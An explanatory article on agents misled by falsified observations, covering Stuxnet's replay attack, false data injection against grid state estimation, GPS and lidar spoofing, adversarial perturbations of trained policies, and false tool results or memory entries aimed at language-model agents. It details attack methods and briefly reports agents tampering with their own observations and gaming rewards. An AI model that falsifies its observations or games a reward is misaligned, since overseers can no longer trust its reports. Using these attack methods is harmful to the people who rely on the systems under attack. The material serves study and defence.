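# AI agents acting on falsified observations

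## What it means for an agent to act on falsified observations

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It learns about the state, which is how the world actually is at a given step, through its observations. An observation is falsified when something alters it on its way to the agent so that it misreports the state or the agent's own actions. Examples include stuck gauges at fuel depots and false search results served to a language model. In either case, an agent that competently pursues a harmless goal can cause harm while its own records show success.

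Suppose a controller must keep the water in a tank at 50 cm, and the tank's rim is at 58 cm. For each centimetre that the sensor reading falls below 50, the controller adds 1 cm of water. Hidden software between the sensor and the controller subtracts 10 from every reading. When the water is at the correct level of 50 cm, the controller reads 40 and adds 10 cm. It then reads 50 and records success, but the true level is 60 cm and the tank overflows.

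The controller applied a correct rule to the number it received, and no part of it malfunctioned. Its log is consistent and records that it found a shortfall and corrected it, so an auditor who checked only the log would pass the controller.

### The loop, in words and in notation

An agent receives an observation of the world's current state, and its policy, the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, selects an action. The action moves the world to a new state, and the loop repeats. Many agents also receive a reward, a number that scores how well they are doing. An observation attack deliberately alters what the agent observes but does not itself change the world or the policy. The agent then chooses an action based on the altered observation, but the action's consequences depend on the actual state.

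Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put this compactly. Write s for the state, a for the action, π for the policy and ν for the falsifier's rule. The agent receives o = ν(s) and acts by π(a | ν(s)), but the next state s′ still depends on the true s and on a. In the tank, ν(s) = s − 10, the policy adds 50 − o, and the new level is the old level plus whatever the controller adds:

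s′ = s + (50 − (s − 10)) = 60

One step takes the water to 60 from any starting level below that. With an offset of b centimetres instead of 10, the water would reach 50 + b, so an offset of 8 or less would spill nothing. Zhang and colleagues limit the falsifier in much the same way, through a set B(s) of the observations it may present in state s. The largest change that such a limit allows is called the perturbation budget.

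They also point out that a fixed policy and a fixed falsifier together act as a single policy. For the tank, the combined rule is a = 60 − s. A controller with an accurate sensor and a target of 60 would follow the same rule, so someone who watched only the water could not tell whether the reading was false or the target was wrong.

Researchers usually describe the loop as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent observes the state directly. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent instead receives observation o with probability O(o | s) when the true state is s, as with a gauge that has random error. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to compensate, in which the agent keeps a belief state, an estimate of how likely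 each true state is, and updates it after each action and observation. But the update relies on O. If a tank controller's O correctly specified that the gauge reads 10 low, the controller would add the 10 back and leave the water at 50.

The literature seems to disagree on whether a falsifier fits into this model. Zhang and colleagues hold that it does not, because fixed observation probabilities cannot express a worst case. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) includes the adversary in the observation function, so that the agent acts in an altered POMDP. Each position is right about a different kind of falsifier. A falsifier that follows a fixed rule amounts to another observation function, which an agent could in principle learn. But if an attacker chooses the rule after studying the agent's policy, the agent cannot learn it beforehand.

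*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward, which the designers intend, from the observed reward, which reaches the agent. Suppose the tank controller's score is minus the distance between the level and 50, computed from the gauge. Before the controller acts, the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is −10. Afterwards, the true reward is −10 and the observed reward is 0, so an agent that learned from the observed score would learn to flood the room. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) assumes that an agent in operation works out its reward from its own history of actions and observations. The reward is then not an independent check, because whoever falsifies the observations can change the reward too.

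### Where falsification can enter

| Entry point | What the agent normally gets there | A falsification that could flood the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A measurement of the state | The gauge reads 10 cm low |
| Reward | A score for its conduct | The score peaks at 60 cm |
| Tool result | Text or data from a program, search engine or other service that it calls | The plant database reports an outflow of 10 cm that never happened |
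| Stored memory | Entries about earlier sessions | A planted note records that the gauge reads 10 cm high |
| The agent's own output | Its earlier messages and commands | The log omits its last command to add water, and it repeats the command |
| Description of its situation | What operators tell it about where it is running | The briefing calls the tank a simulation, in which a spill costs nothing |

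A simple controller may have only a sensor, but an agent built on a language model can have all six, and most of them reach it as text in a single running record. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) models such agents as a loop in which the environment appends each tool result to the history before the agent chooses its next action. A false result can therefore affect every later choice.

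Some entry points are easier for an outsider to reach than others. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an adversary placed between tool and agent, who can change what the tool returns but has no access to the agent's weights, internal state or standing instructions. They rate the attack as most feasible where agents find third-party tools through their descriptions or retrieve from collections that users contribute to, moderately feasible where agents search the web, and less feasible in sandboxed deployments. In the threat model of *Utility Under Attack* (2026), the adversary plants false entries in the agent's stored memory through ordinary channels, such as a web page the agent browses. Nothing looks wrong at the time, and the agent acts on the entries in a later session.

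Some ways of subverting an agent are not in the table. Wu and colleagues list five targets of attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. A saboteur could change the environment by jamming the tank's inlet valve open, or change the policy by rewriting the controller's rule. The readings can remain true in both cases.

### Four origins

The same false reading can come from a fault, from an attacker, from the agent itself or from designers who stage a test.

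A fault can falsify an observation without anyone intending it. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol. The official account, the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, lists two forms of level control on the tank. Employees used a gauge to monitor the filling, and an independent switch was meant to close down operations if the petrol reached a high level. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty filling controls* (2006), the gauge reading stayed the same from about 3 a.m. while petrol flowed in at 550 cubic metres an hour. The tank was full by about 5.20. At that rate, nearly 1,300 cubic metres had gone in without changing the reading, and the pumping continued until petrol overflowed and formed a cloud of vapour.

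Unlike a fault, an attacker chooses the false reading for its effect. SWaT, a water-treatment testbed used in security research, has a first stage much like the tank example, with a raw-water tank, a level sensor, an inlet valve and a pump. *Attack Rules* (2021) compares two ways to overflow the tank. An attacker could simply force the inlet valve to stay open, but an operator would easily spot a level far above its proper range. An attacker who also spoofs the level reading, keeping it between the low and high marks, removes that clue. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes a recorded attack of this kind on the testbed, in which the attackers manipulated the same sensor and switched off a pump to overflow the tank. Concealment was also a priority in Stuxnet, an attack on industrial equipment that Franzmeyer and colleagues mention.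 Attackers can also aim to redirect an agent rather than cause a breakdown. In *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025), the adversary alters a robot's sensor observations, within a cost budget, to lead it to a decoy goal.

A second gauge helps against a fault unless both fail together, as happened at Buncefield. It helps against an attacker only if the attacker cannot reach both. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), which has agents check what a web page shows against several separate channels, states that its guarantee does not hold when one adversary controls all of them.

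An agent can also falsify its own observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In the paper's gridworld version, an agent scored on the diamonds visible in a goal area can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. Both examples are hypothetical, and the paper notes that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it also needs them to act well. This case differs somewhat from the others because the agent may be fully informed about an alteration it made, while the people who rely on the score are misinformed.

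Finally, test designers falsify observations on purpose, usually without harm. Zhan and colleagues built a test harness called POTEMKIN that intercepts an agent's tool calls and returns doctored results to measure how far the agent goes along with them. *AgentLSD* (2026) plants decoys such as fake credentials in security exercises, and an agent that interacts with a decoy shows that it was fooled. The danger in staged tests is that an agent may treat a real system as part of the test, as happened in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

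### False evidence, inserted instructions and wrong goals

Prompt injection, the best-known attack on language-model agents, often reaches them by the same routes as false evidence. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines it as an attempt to redirect a system through an instruction that an attacker has written into untrusted content. False evidence instead changes the facts the agent relies on while it carries out its original task.

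*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference between a planted command and a false claim with two messages that an agent might find while shopping for airline tickets. Both offer tickets for £100. One also tells the agent to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones, while the other contains no command but promises a 90% refund after three days. Buying from the second seller is the right choice if the seller honours the promise, but the same message is an attack if the seller is lying. The wording alone cannot show which it is, so Schlichtkrull argues that defences built to find hidden commands do not help against such attacks, and that agents have to check claims against other evidence.

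Kariyappa and colleagues compare two attacks that differ only in whether the injected text gives an instruction or makes a false claim. A user asks for rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The listing shows platform ratings of 4.5 for Honest Bowl and 3.9 for Attacker Noodles, and each merchant writes its own descriptive tags. When the attacker's tags contain an instruction to ignore the other restaurants, a guardrail that reviews the agent's actions blocks the purchase. When the same tags claim a platform rating of 4.9, the agent makes the same purchase and the guardrail approves it, because the purchase is the correct response to the listing as it now reads. The paper calls this provenance overreach, because a merchant's tag has no authority to report the platform's ratings. That category is slightly wider than falsification, since a tag could overreach and still be accurate.

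Indirect prompt injection and false evidence also exploit different failures. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trace indirect prompt injection to the agent's failure to separate directives from data, which leads it to read content as a command. An agent given false evidence can separate the two correctly and still err. An attacker may also combine injection with false evidence, as when an inserted command is labelled as coming from the system and so falsely reports who wrote it.

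A wrongly specified goal is a related problem. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent trained on a boat-racing game that went in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. Their formalism classes both this and sensor errors as corrupted reward, because in both the observed reward differs from the true one. Distinguishing them helps in finding a remedy, and this can be done by checking whether the harm stops when the observations are restored. The tank controller stops at 50 once the subtraction is removed, but the boat would keep circling because its observations were already correct.

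### What could the agent have noticed, and what should it have done?

These two questions apply at every entry point, and the tank example shows that the answers depend on what other information the agent has. The readings alone, 40 and then 50 after 10 cm of added water, match what an honest gauge would give in a tank that really was 10 cm short, so the controller can't detect the offset from those two numbers. A controller that remembers a previous reading of 50, and knows that no water has left the tank since, has reason to question a sudden reading of 40. It gets more evidence if it keeps running after the spill, because the level settles at 58 and the reading at 48, and each further 2 cm of water it adds leaves the reading unchanged.

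The staff at Buncefield had such a clue, because the gauge stood still for more than two hours during filling. A reading that moves can be harder to doubt. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005) reports that at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, a level indicator wrongly showed the liquid in a tower falling back toward normal for nearly six hours, up to the explosion. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). A falling level is not odd in itself, so to catch the error, someone would have had to compare it with the flows into and out of the tower.

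It is harder to say what an agent should do when it doubts an observation. A controller that shuts the inlet at every odd reading will not cause a flood, but if the tank level falls too low, the first stage of SWaT cannot supply the later stages. Pouring more slowly delays an overflow, but the delay helps only if it brings new evidence. Suppose the tank controller cautiously makes up half of each shortfall from a target of 50. It reads 40, then 45, then 47.5, as it would with a sound gauge in a tank slowly filling toward 50, and the third pour goes over the rim.

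## Replayed and fabricated sensor readings in physical systems

The simplest way to falsify sensor readings is a replay attack, in which an attacker records normal readings and later feeds them to the system in place of current ones. For example, an attacker could record a tank's level gauge at 50 cm, loop the recording and jam the inlet open. The controller would keep receiving readings of 50 cm and, following its rule correctly, would do nothing. The attacker needs no model of the plant, and the readings look natural because the recording contains the sensor's real noise.

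### Stuxnet

The best-known replay attack was part of Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas in groups of 164 called cascades, each divided into 15 stages. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the centrifuge model as an obsolete design that Iran never managed to run reliably. Iran compensated with a protection system that kept a cascade working when individual centrifuges failed. When a centrifuge vibrated, valves isolated it from the rest. Isolating several centrifuges in one stage raised the gas pressure there, and an exhaust valve opened once a pressure sensor's reading passed a set threshold.

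The earlier of Stuxnet's two attack routines disabled this protection and raised the pressure. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues reconstruct its steps from a version submitted to a malware-scanning service in 2007. The code first waited for the plant to settle. The auxiliary valves, which control the flow of gas through each stage and the whole cascade, had to hold their positions for 300 consecutive snapshots. One cascade also had to have run for more than 35 days, or all the cascades for a combined total of more than 297 days. The code then recorded the controller's inputs once a second for 21 seconds.

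During the attack, those 21 seconds played in a loop. According to Langner, the loop fed the plant's own control program, any software alarm routines and the control room screens. The control program kept running, but on old inputs, and its commands no longer reached the valves.

Meanwhile the malicious code closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked. It shut off every centrifuge in the stages at both ends, where gas normally leaves, but none in the stage where gas enters, so gas kept flowing in and could not get out.

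The exhaust valves should still have relieved the pressure, because each stage had a small pressure controller that received its signal directly from the sensor. Langner infers, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet defeated these controllers by changing their calibration, which converts the sensor's electrical signal into a pressure. After the change, every signal would convert to normal pressure, so the exhaust valves would stay shut however high the real pressure rose. If he is right, the attack sent recorded readings to the operators and the main program, and made the pressure controllers convert real signals into false readings.

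The two analyses differ on how much damage the attackers wanted. McDonald and colleagues found that the code waited for the pressure near the feed stage to exceed five times its expected value, or for a time limit of about two hours. They write that the gas could turn solid at that pressure. Langner doubts that this was the aim, because solidified gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks the attackers meant to strain the rotors so that they broke early, which would have looked like ordinary trouble at Natanz.

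From 2009 the attackers used a simpler routine that targeted the controllers for rotor speed. Langner gives the normal speed as 63,000 revolutions per minute. Stuxnet set the controllers to 84,600 for 15 minutes, and about a month later to 120 and then back up, over 50 minutes. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security firm Symantec, lists the same commands as drive frequencies of 1,410, 2 and 1,064 hertz. The rotors may never have reached these speeds. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) note in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that the slow-down might have lowered the frequency by less than 200 hertz before time ran out.

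Accounts conflict on what the monitoring system showed during the speed attack. The *Dossier* reports that Stuxnet played earlier frequencies back to it. Langner calls this a common misconception and says that only the pressure attack used replay. In his account, the speed attack instead suspended the control program that normally refreshed the speed values in the controller's memory, so any screen that read the memory would have kept showing the last normal values. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) repeats a popular version in which operators watched recordings made weeks earlier, but the code for the pressure attack recorded its loop just before closing the valves.

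On either account the displayed speed would have been normal. A frozen value was enough at Natanz because rotor speed is constant in normal operation. At Buncefield, by contrast, the motionless gauge was a clue because petrol was flowing into the tank. Langner notes that, even without the control system, staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

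Besides falsifying the display, Stuxnet blocked a section of the original program that, according to the *Dossier*, may have handled emergency shutdown. If so, operators who noticed something wrong could not have used it to stop the machines safely. The protection system remained active during the speed attack, however, which Langner takes as further evidence that the attackers did not want a catastrophe.

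Researchers can read the code, but their evidence of the damage is indirect. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692 installed. They rely on reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors found centrifuges disconnected in 11 of the 18 cascades of one module. Officials close to the agency put the usual failure rate at up to ten per cent a year, and Albright and colleagues judge that more centrifuges broke than expected. In November 2010, Iran's president said that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

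None of this proves that Stuxnet broke the thousand machines. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the type of drive equipment that the code targets. They also consider faulty manufacture as an explanation, but find it weaker because it does not explain why the machines took so long to fail. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggests that the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran on balance. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were disappearing, though this does not rule out damage, since output stayed far below the machines' design capacity. A later report from Albright's institute, quoted in Iran Times, concluded that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium.

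The removal of the thousand centrifuges is also weak evidence for what replay can do, because it fits the timing of the speed attack, in which Langner finds no replay. McDonald and colleagues say nobody knows whether the pressure attack, which replayed a 21-second loop of sensor readings, succeeded. Stuxnet's code does show that its creators thought a replay would conceal the attack well enough, and that they chose carefully when to start it.

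Replayed readings are convincing only while the plant would otherwise have been steady, which is why the code waited so long before recording. They also don't respond to anything the controller does. If a suspicious operator let 5 cm of water out of the tank, the replayed gauge would still read 50. A defence called watermarking uses this weakness to detect replay, by adding small secret variations to the control signal and checking for their effect in the readings.

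### Fabricated readings that agree with each other

Demand on a power grid changes all day, so a looped recording would soon stop matching current conditions. But an attacker who knows how the grid's readings depend on one another can calculate false readings that are consistent with one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter presented this method in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) and extended it in a journal article with the same title (2011).

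A grid's control centre has to estimate the state of the network from its meters. In the simplified linear model that Liu and colleagues use, the readings z depend on the state x as follows:

z = Hx + e

Here x lists the unknown quantities, usually the voltage angles at different points of the grid, and e is the random error of the meters. The matrix H, which follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, specifies how much each reading changes when each unknown changes. There are at least as many readings as unknowns, and usually more. The control centre therefore looks for the estimate x̂ that fits all the readings best, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. With the weights in a matrix W, that estimate is

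x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The control centre then checks x̂ by calculating the readings the meters should have given if it were right, Hx̂, and subtracting them from the actual readings, z. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its length exceeds a threshold τ, the system raises an alarm. A single broken meter usually produces a large residual because its reading is inconsistent with the others.

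Now suppose that an attacker picks any error c and adds Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

x̂′ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH cancels to leave c unchanged. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by exactly c, and the residual is unchanged. If the original readings raised no alarm, the false ones raise none either, whatever the size of c, because Hc is the change that accurate meters would have shown if the state had really moved by c. The check can only test whether the readings are consistent with some possible state of the grid, and the false readings are.

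For example, suppose the tank has three equally accurate gauges. Each measures the same level, so H is a column of three ones and the best estimate is the average of their readings.

| Falsification | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Add 5 to all three | 55, 55, 55 | 55 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Add 6 to one | 56, 50, 50 | 52 | 4, −2, −2 |

Adding 5 to all three gauge readings raises the estimate by 5 but leaves the residuals unchanged, so the alarm cannot detect it. Adding 6 to one reading raises the estimate by only 2 and leaves residuals of 4, −2 and −2. This false addition, (6, 0, 0), is the sum of (2, 2, 2) and (4, −2, −2). The alarm cannot detect the first part, which has the form Hc, but it responds to the second, which no change in the water level could produce.

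In that case, the residual has a length of about 4.9, so the alarm would sound with a threshold of 4 but not with a threshold of 5. Real gauges are noisy, so the threshold has to be high enough that ordinary disagreement between them doesn't set off the alarm. Liu and colleagues show that an attacker can use this tolerance to add further error, in what they call generalized false data injection.

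One untampered gauge is enough to prevent a perfectly hidden attack on the tank, because changing the other two together would make them disagree with it. Grids are less protected than this example suggests. Liu and colleagues prove that a hidden attack always exists when the attacker controls more meters than the total number of meters minus the number of unknowns. For the tank, that is more than 3 − 1 = 2 gauges, or all three. In a grid, however, each unknown affects only the meters near it, so an attacker can often succeed with far fewer meters than this threshold. In simulations on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to control 10 meters in most cases to change one chosen unknown by a chosen amount.

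The main practical obstacle for the attacker is knowing H, which depends on the grid's layout. The layout changes often through maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also reach the right meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or alter their readings on the way to the control centre. Liu and colleagues add that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and that experienced operators may notice a strange estimate even when no alarm sounds. Their evidence is a proof about a widely used check, supported by simulation, rather than an attack on a working grid.

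The result applies to any agent that combines several sensors and treats agreement among them as evidence that their readings are accurate. In satellite navigation, a single transmitter can alter all the relevant readings at once.

### Vehicles that misjudge their own movement

A satellite-navigation receiver, such as one for the Global Positioning System (GPS), calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. Jamming drowns these signals in noise. The receiver then usually reports that it has no position, so the crew knows that something is missing. Spoofing replaces the signals with imitations that make the receiver keep reporting a position, but a wrong one, so only spoofing gives the vehicle a falsified observation in the full sense.

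The vehicle's own corrections then carry it off course. Suppose a ship is on its intended line, but false signals place it 100 metres to the left. The autopilot steers 100 metres to the right, and the display shows the ship back on the line when it is actually 100 metres off. As with the tank's offset gauge, the system causes the error by responding correctly to a false reading.

*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys, 2017) describes an experiment on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, which the University of Texas at Austin announced in 2013. From the upper deck, the researchers aimed weak imitation signals at the yacht's two GPS antennas, raised their strength until the receivers followed them, and then gradually shifted the reported position. The crew corrected what looked like small deviations. After several corrections, the yacht was on a parallel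 track hundreds of metres from the intended one, while the electronic chart showed a straight line. The second antenna was no help because both received the same false signals, just as all three gauges in the table rose by 5.

False GPS signals do not affect a ship's other instruments, such as its compass and speed log. Bhatti and Humphreys found that these instruments were not enough to identify a slow enough deception, because any discrepancy between the compass heading and the GPS track could be explained by a changing ocean current.

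The cause of an incident is much harder to establish outside experiments, and public reports often use "jamming" to mean spoofing as well. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. The maritime analytics firm Windward named GPS interference as the likely cause. In June 2025 the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided in the Gulf of Oman while many ships in the region were broadcasting false positions. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to one vessel's navigational misjudgement. Spoofing may have led to that misjudgement or played no part in it, so the case shows that the danger is plausible but doesn't prove the cause.

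In the most publicized aircraft case of 2025, the European Commission said that jamming had disrupted the GPS of a plane carrying its president, Ursula von der Leyen, as it approached Plovdiv, Bulgaria, on 31 August. The tracking service Flightradar24 replied that the aircraft had reported good GPS signal quality throughout the flight. Even by the Commission's account, the pilots knew they had lost a source of information, and they landed safely by other means.

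### False echoes and hidden obstacles

Many automated cars detect their surroundings with lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time the echoes take to return. An attacker with a laser can send the sensor extra pulses, which it may record as echoes from an object that is not there. The attacker can also disrupt the genuine echoes so that the sensor fails to detect a real object.

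Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured both kinds of attack on nine lidar models and tested the effect on three main types of object-detection software. Earlier research had relied on a single older model. Older sensors fire pulses at predictable times, so an attacker can time false echoes to form a chosen shape. Many newer sensors randomize the timing, and some give their pulses a pattern, or fingerprint, to distinguish their own echoes from false ones.

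Random timing largely prevented the researchers from drawing chosen shapes, but they could still hide real objects by firing pulses at a high rate, which did not require matching the sensor's rhythm. Fingerprinting gave better protection. In a follow-up, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025), the same group hid an object from a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour in at least 96% of attempts. They also devised a version of the attack that worked against fingerprinting, although it required knowledge of the sensor's scanning pattern.

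Newer lidars therefore resist attacks that add fake obstacles better than attacks that hide real ones. The second kind is probably more dangerous because passengers are less likely to notice it. They can see and question a car braking for a fake obstacle, but a car that misses a real one continues at its normal speed, as it should on an empty road.

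## Attacks on the observations of trained policies

Engineers wrote the rules that the controllers at Natanz followed. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error, adjusting it to collect more reward. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody specifies how it should respond to each possible observation. A change to an observation that is too small to mislead a person can therefore make the agent choose a different action.

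Stuxnet replayed earlier readings to conceal damage that its other code was doing. An attack on a trained policy may need only false observations, because the agent's own actions do the damage.

### Small changes to images

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play four Atari games, then altered the screen images the policies received after training. For each pixel, they calculated whether making it brighter or darker would make the policy less likely to choose its preferred action, and shifted it in that direction by a small amount ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. This change is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered image in that format would erase it. This version of the attack requires access to the policy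 network's weights.

Some attacks changed a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, the most effective change of this kind drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. Changes calculated against one policy often worked on another policy for the same game, though less well, so an attacker may not need the target policy's weights.

An attacker who alters every image is more likely to be detected, and many of the alterations have little effect. In Pong, for example, a wrong move matters little while the ball is far away. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the policy strongly preferred its best action to its worst, which suggests that the choice matters. In five Atari games, attacking about a quarter of the steps reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking all of them.

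The second attack by Lin and colleagues lured the agent to a state chosen by the attacker. A model trained on video predicted the frames that would follow a sequence of actions, and a planner searched for a sequence that ended near the target state. The attacker altered the current frame so that the agent took the first action of the plan, then made a new plan from the next frame. The researchers report a success rate above 70%.

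### The worst attacker within a budget

A policy that withstands these attacks might still fail against the next one. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked how much harm any attacker could do if its changes to the observations were limited. In their model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, the attacker can replace the true state s only with an observation from a set B(s). For images, B(s) usually contains every image in which each pixel is within ε of its true value.

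The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with each later step counting for less by a discount factor γ. For a fixed policy π, the value under the worst attacker is

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

Here ŝ is the state the attacker shows the agent, while the reward R and the probability p of each next state s′ still depend on the true state s. Because the formula includes the value of the next state, the worst-case attacker plans ahead and may allow a good move now to cause a worse one later. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the formula repeatedly converges to the correct values. They assume that the attacker follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

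A game with three states shows what can go wrong. In state 1, action 2 earns a point and leads to state 2, while action 1 earns nothing and keeps the agent in state 1. In states 2 and 3, action 1 earns a point and moves the agent from one to the other, while action 2 earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, earning a point at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker may report any state to the agent.

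| Policy | Value with accurate observations | Value under the worst attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Best action for the state shown | 100 from every state | 0 from every state |
| Coin toss | 50 from every state | 50 from every state |
| Always action 1 | 0 from state 1, 100 from states 2 and 3 | The same |

The attacker reports state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in any other state, so the first policy always picks the wrong action. The attacker cannot influence the other two policies because they ignore their observations.

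An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is best from every state and never chooses actions at random. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither property is guaranteed under attack, at least for policies that act only on the current observation. As the table shows, a policy can earn 100 from state 2 only if it chooses action 1 whatever it observes, and it then earns nothing from state 1. Any policy that does better from state 1 earns less than 100 from state 2.

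This attacker is extreme because its budget lets it erase all the information in the observations. For smaller budgets, the paper proves that the loss is at most

α × (the largest change in action probabilities that any permitted observation can cause)

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (the largest reward). In the three-state game α is 19,802, while the most that an agent can lose is 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can change the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. It was more useful as the basis for a defence.

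### Penalties and certificates

During training, the defence penalises the policy for the largest change in action that any observation in B(s) could cause, which teaches it to respond similarly to similar observations. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an ordinary agent's score fell from 21 to −21 when Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of one brightness step in 255. An agent trained with the penalty still scored 21. In a simulated humanoid walking task, the strongest attack they tried cut an ordinary agent's reward from 5,271 to 884, but reduced the reward of an agent trained with the penalty only from 6,624 to 6,074.

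One way to calculate the penalty, called convex relaxation, puts an upper limit on how much the network's output can change. It can also provide a certificate, a proof that no observation within the budget would change a given action. Agents trained with the penalty had certificates for all their actions in Pong but only 47.5% in Road Runner. Certificates for most actions do not guarantee the total reward, because a single uncertified action can take the agent into states it would otherwise never have reached.

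Randomised smoothing provides a certificate without analysing the network's internals. The agent makes many copies of its observation, adds random noise to each, applies the policy to every copy and takes the action that wins most often. Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of the copies, more than half, votes for the winner. Then no change to the observation smaller than

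σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

Suppose the tank's controller opens the inlet whenever the reading is below 50 cm, the true reading is 42 cm and σ is 10 cm. A noisy copy crosses 50 only if its noise exceeds 8 cm, or 0.8 standard deviations, so the controller opens the inlet for about 79% of the copies. An attacker who adds less than 8 cm to the reading leaves that majority in place, and the formula gives the same limit, 10 × 0.8 = 8. A simple threshold policy like this one is the easiest to overturn of all policies with a 79% majority, so the limit holds for the others too. In practice the agent estimates p from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

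Noise can also protect a whole run. Suppose an agent adds fresh noise to each observation and succeeds in a share p of its runs when nobody attacks. If D is the total size of the attacker's changes over a run, calculated in the same way as for an image, the success rate cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

With p at 95% and σ at 10 cm, an attacker who shifts 100 readings by 1 cm each has a D of 10 cm, and the agent still succeeds in at least 74% of runs. But the agent must perform its normal task with noisy observations, and the guaranteed success rate falls towards zero as D grows.

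### Attackers that learn

Testing a policy properly requires something close to the worst attacker, but calculating that attacker exactly is feasible only when there are few states. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) offers a practical substitute, which is to train the attacker as an agent too. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the policy and the world together form an ordinary decision process for the attacker. The attacker observes the true state, its action is the observation it shows the victim, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. A large penalty keeps it within the budget. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train this attacker, and the training needs many runs with the victim but no access to the victim's weights.

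The trained attackers did more damage than earlier ones. In two simulated tasks that reward a robot for moving forward, a strong earlier attack made the robots stop, leaving them less than a tenth of their normal reward. The trained attacker made them move backwards and collect a large negative reward. It also did more damage than earlier attacks to agents trained with the 2020 penalty, so the scores reported for those agents under attack were too favourable.

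The same paper shows that a policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. In one example, a plain table stores the best policy for a small grid with a goal and several traps. An attacker who could misreport the agent's position only as a neighbouring cell made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. The policy was correct for every cell, but it did not allow for errors about which cell the agent was in.

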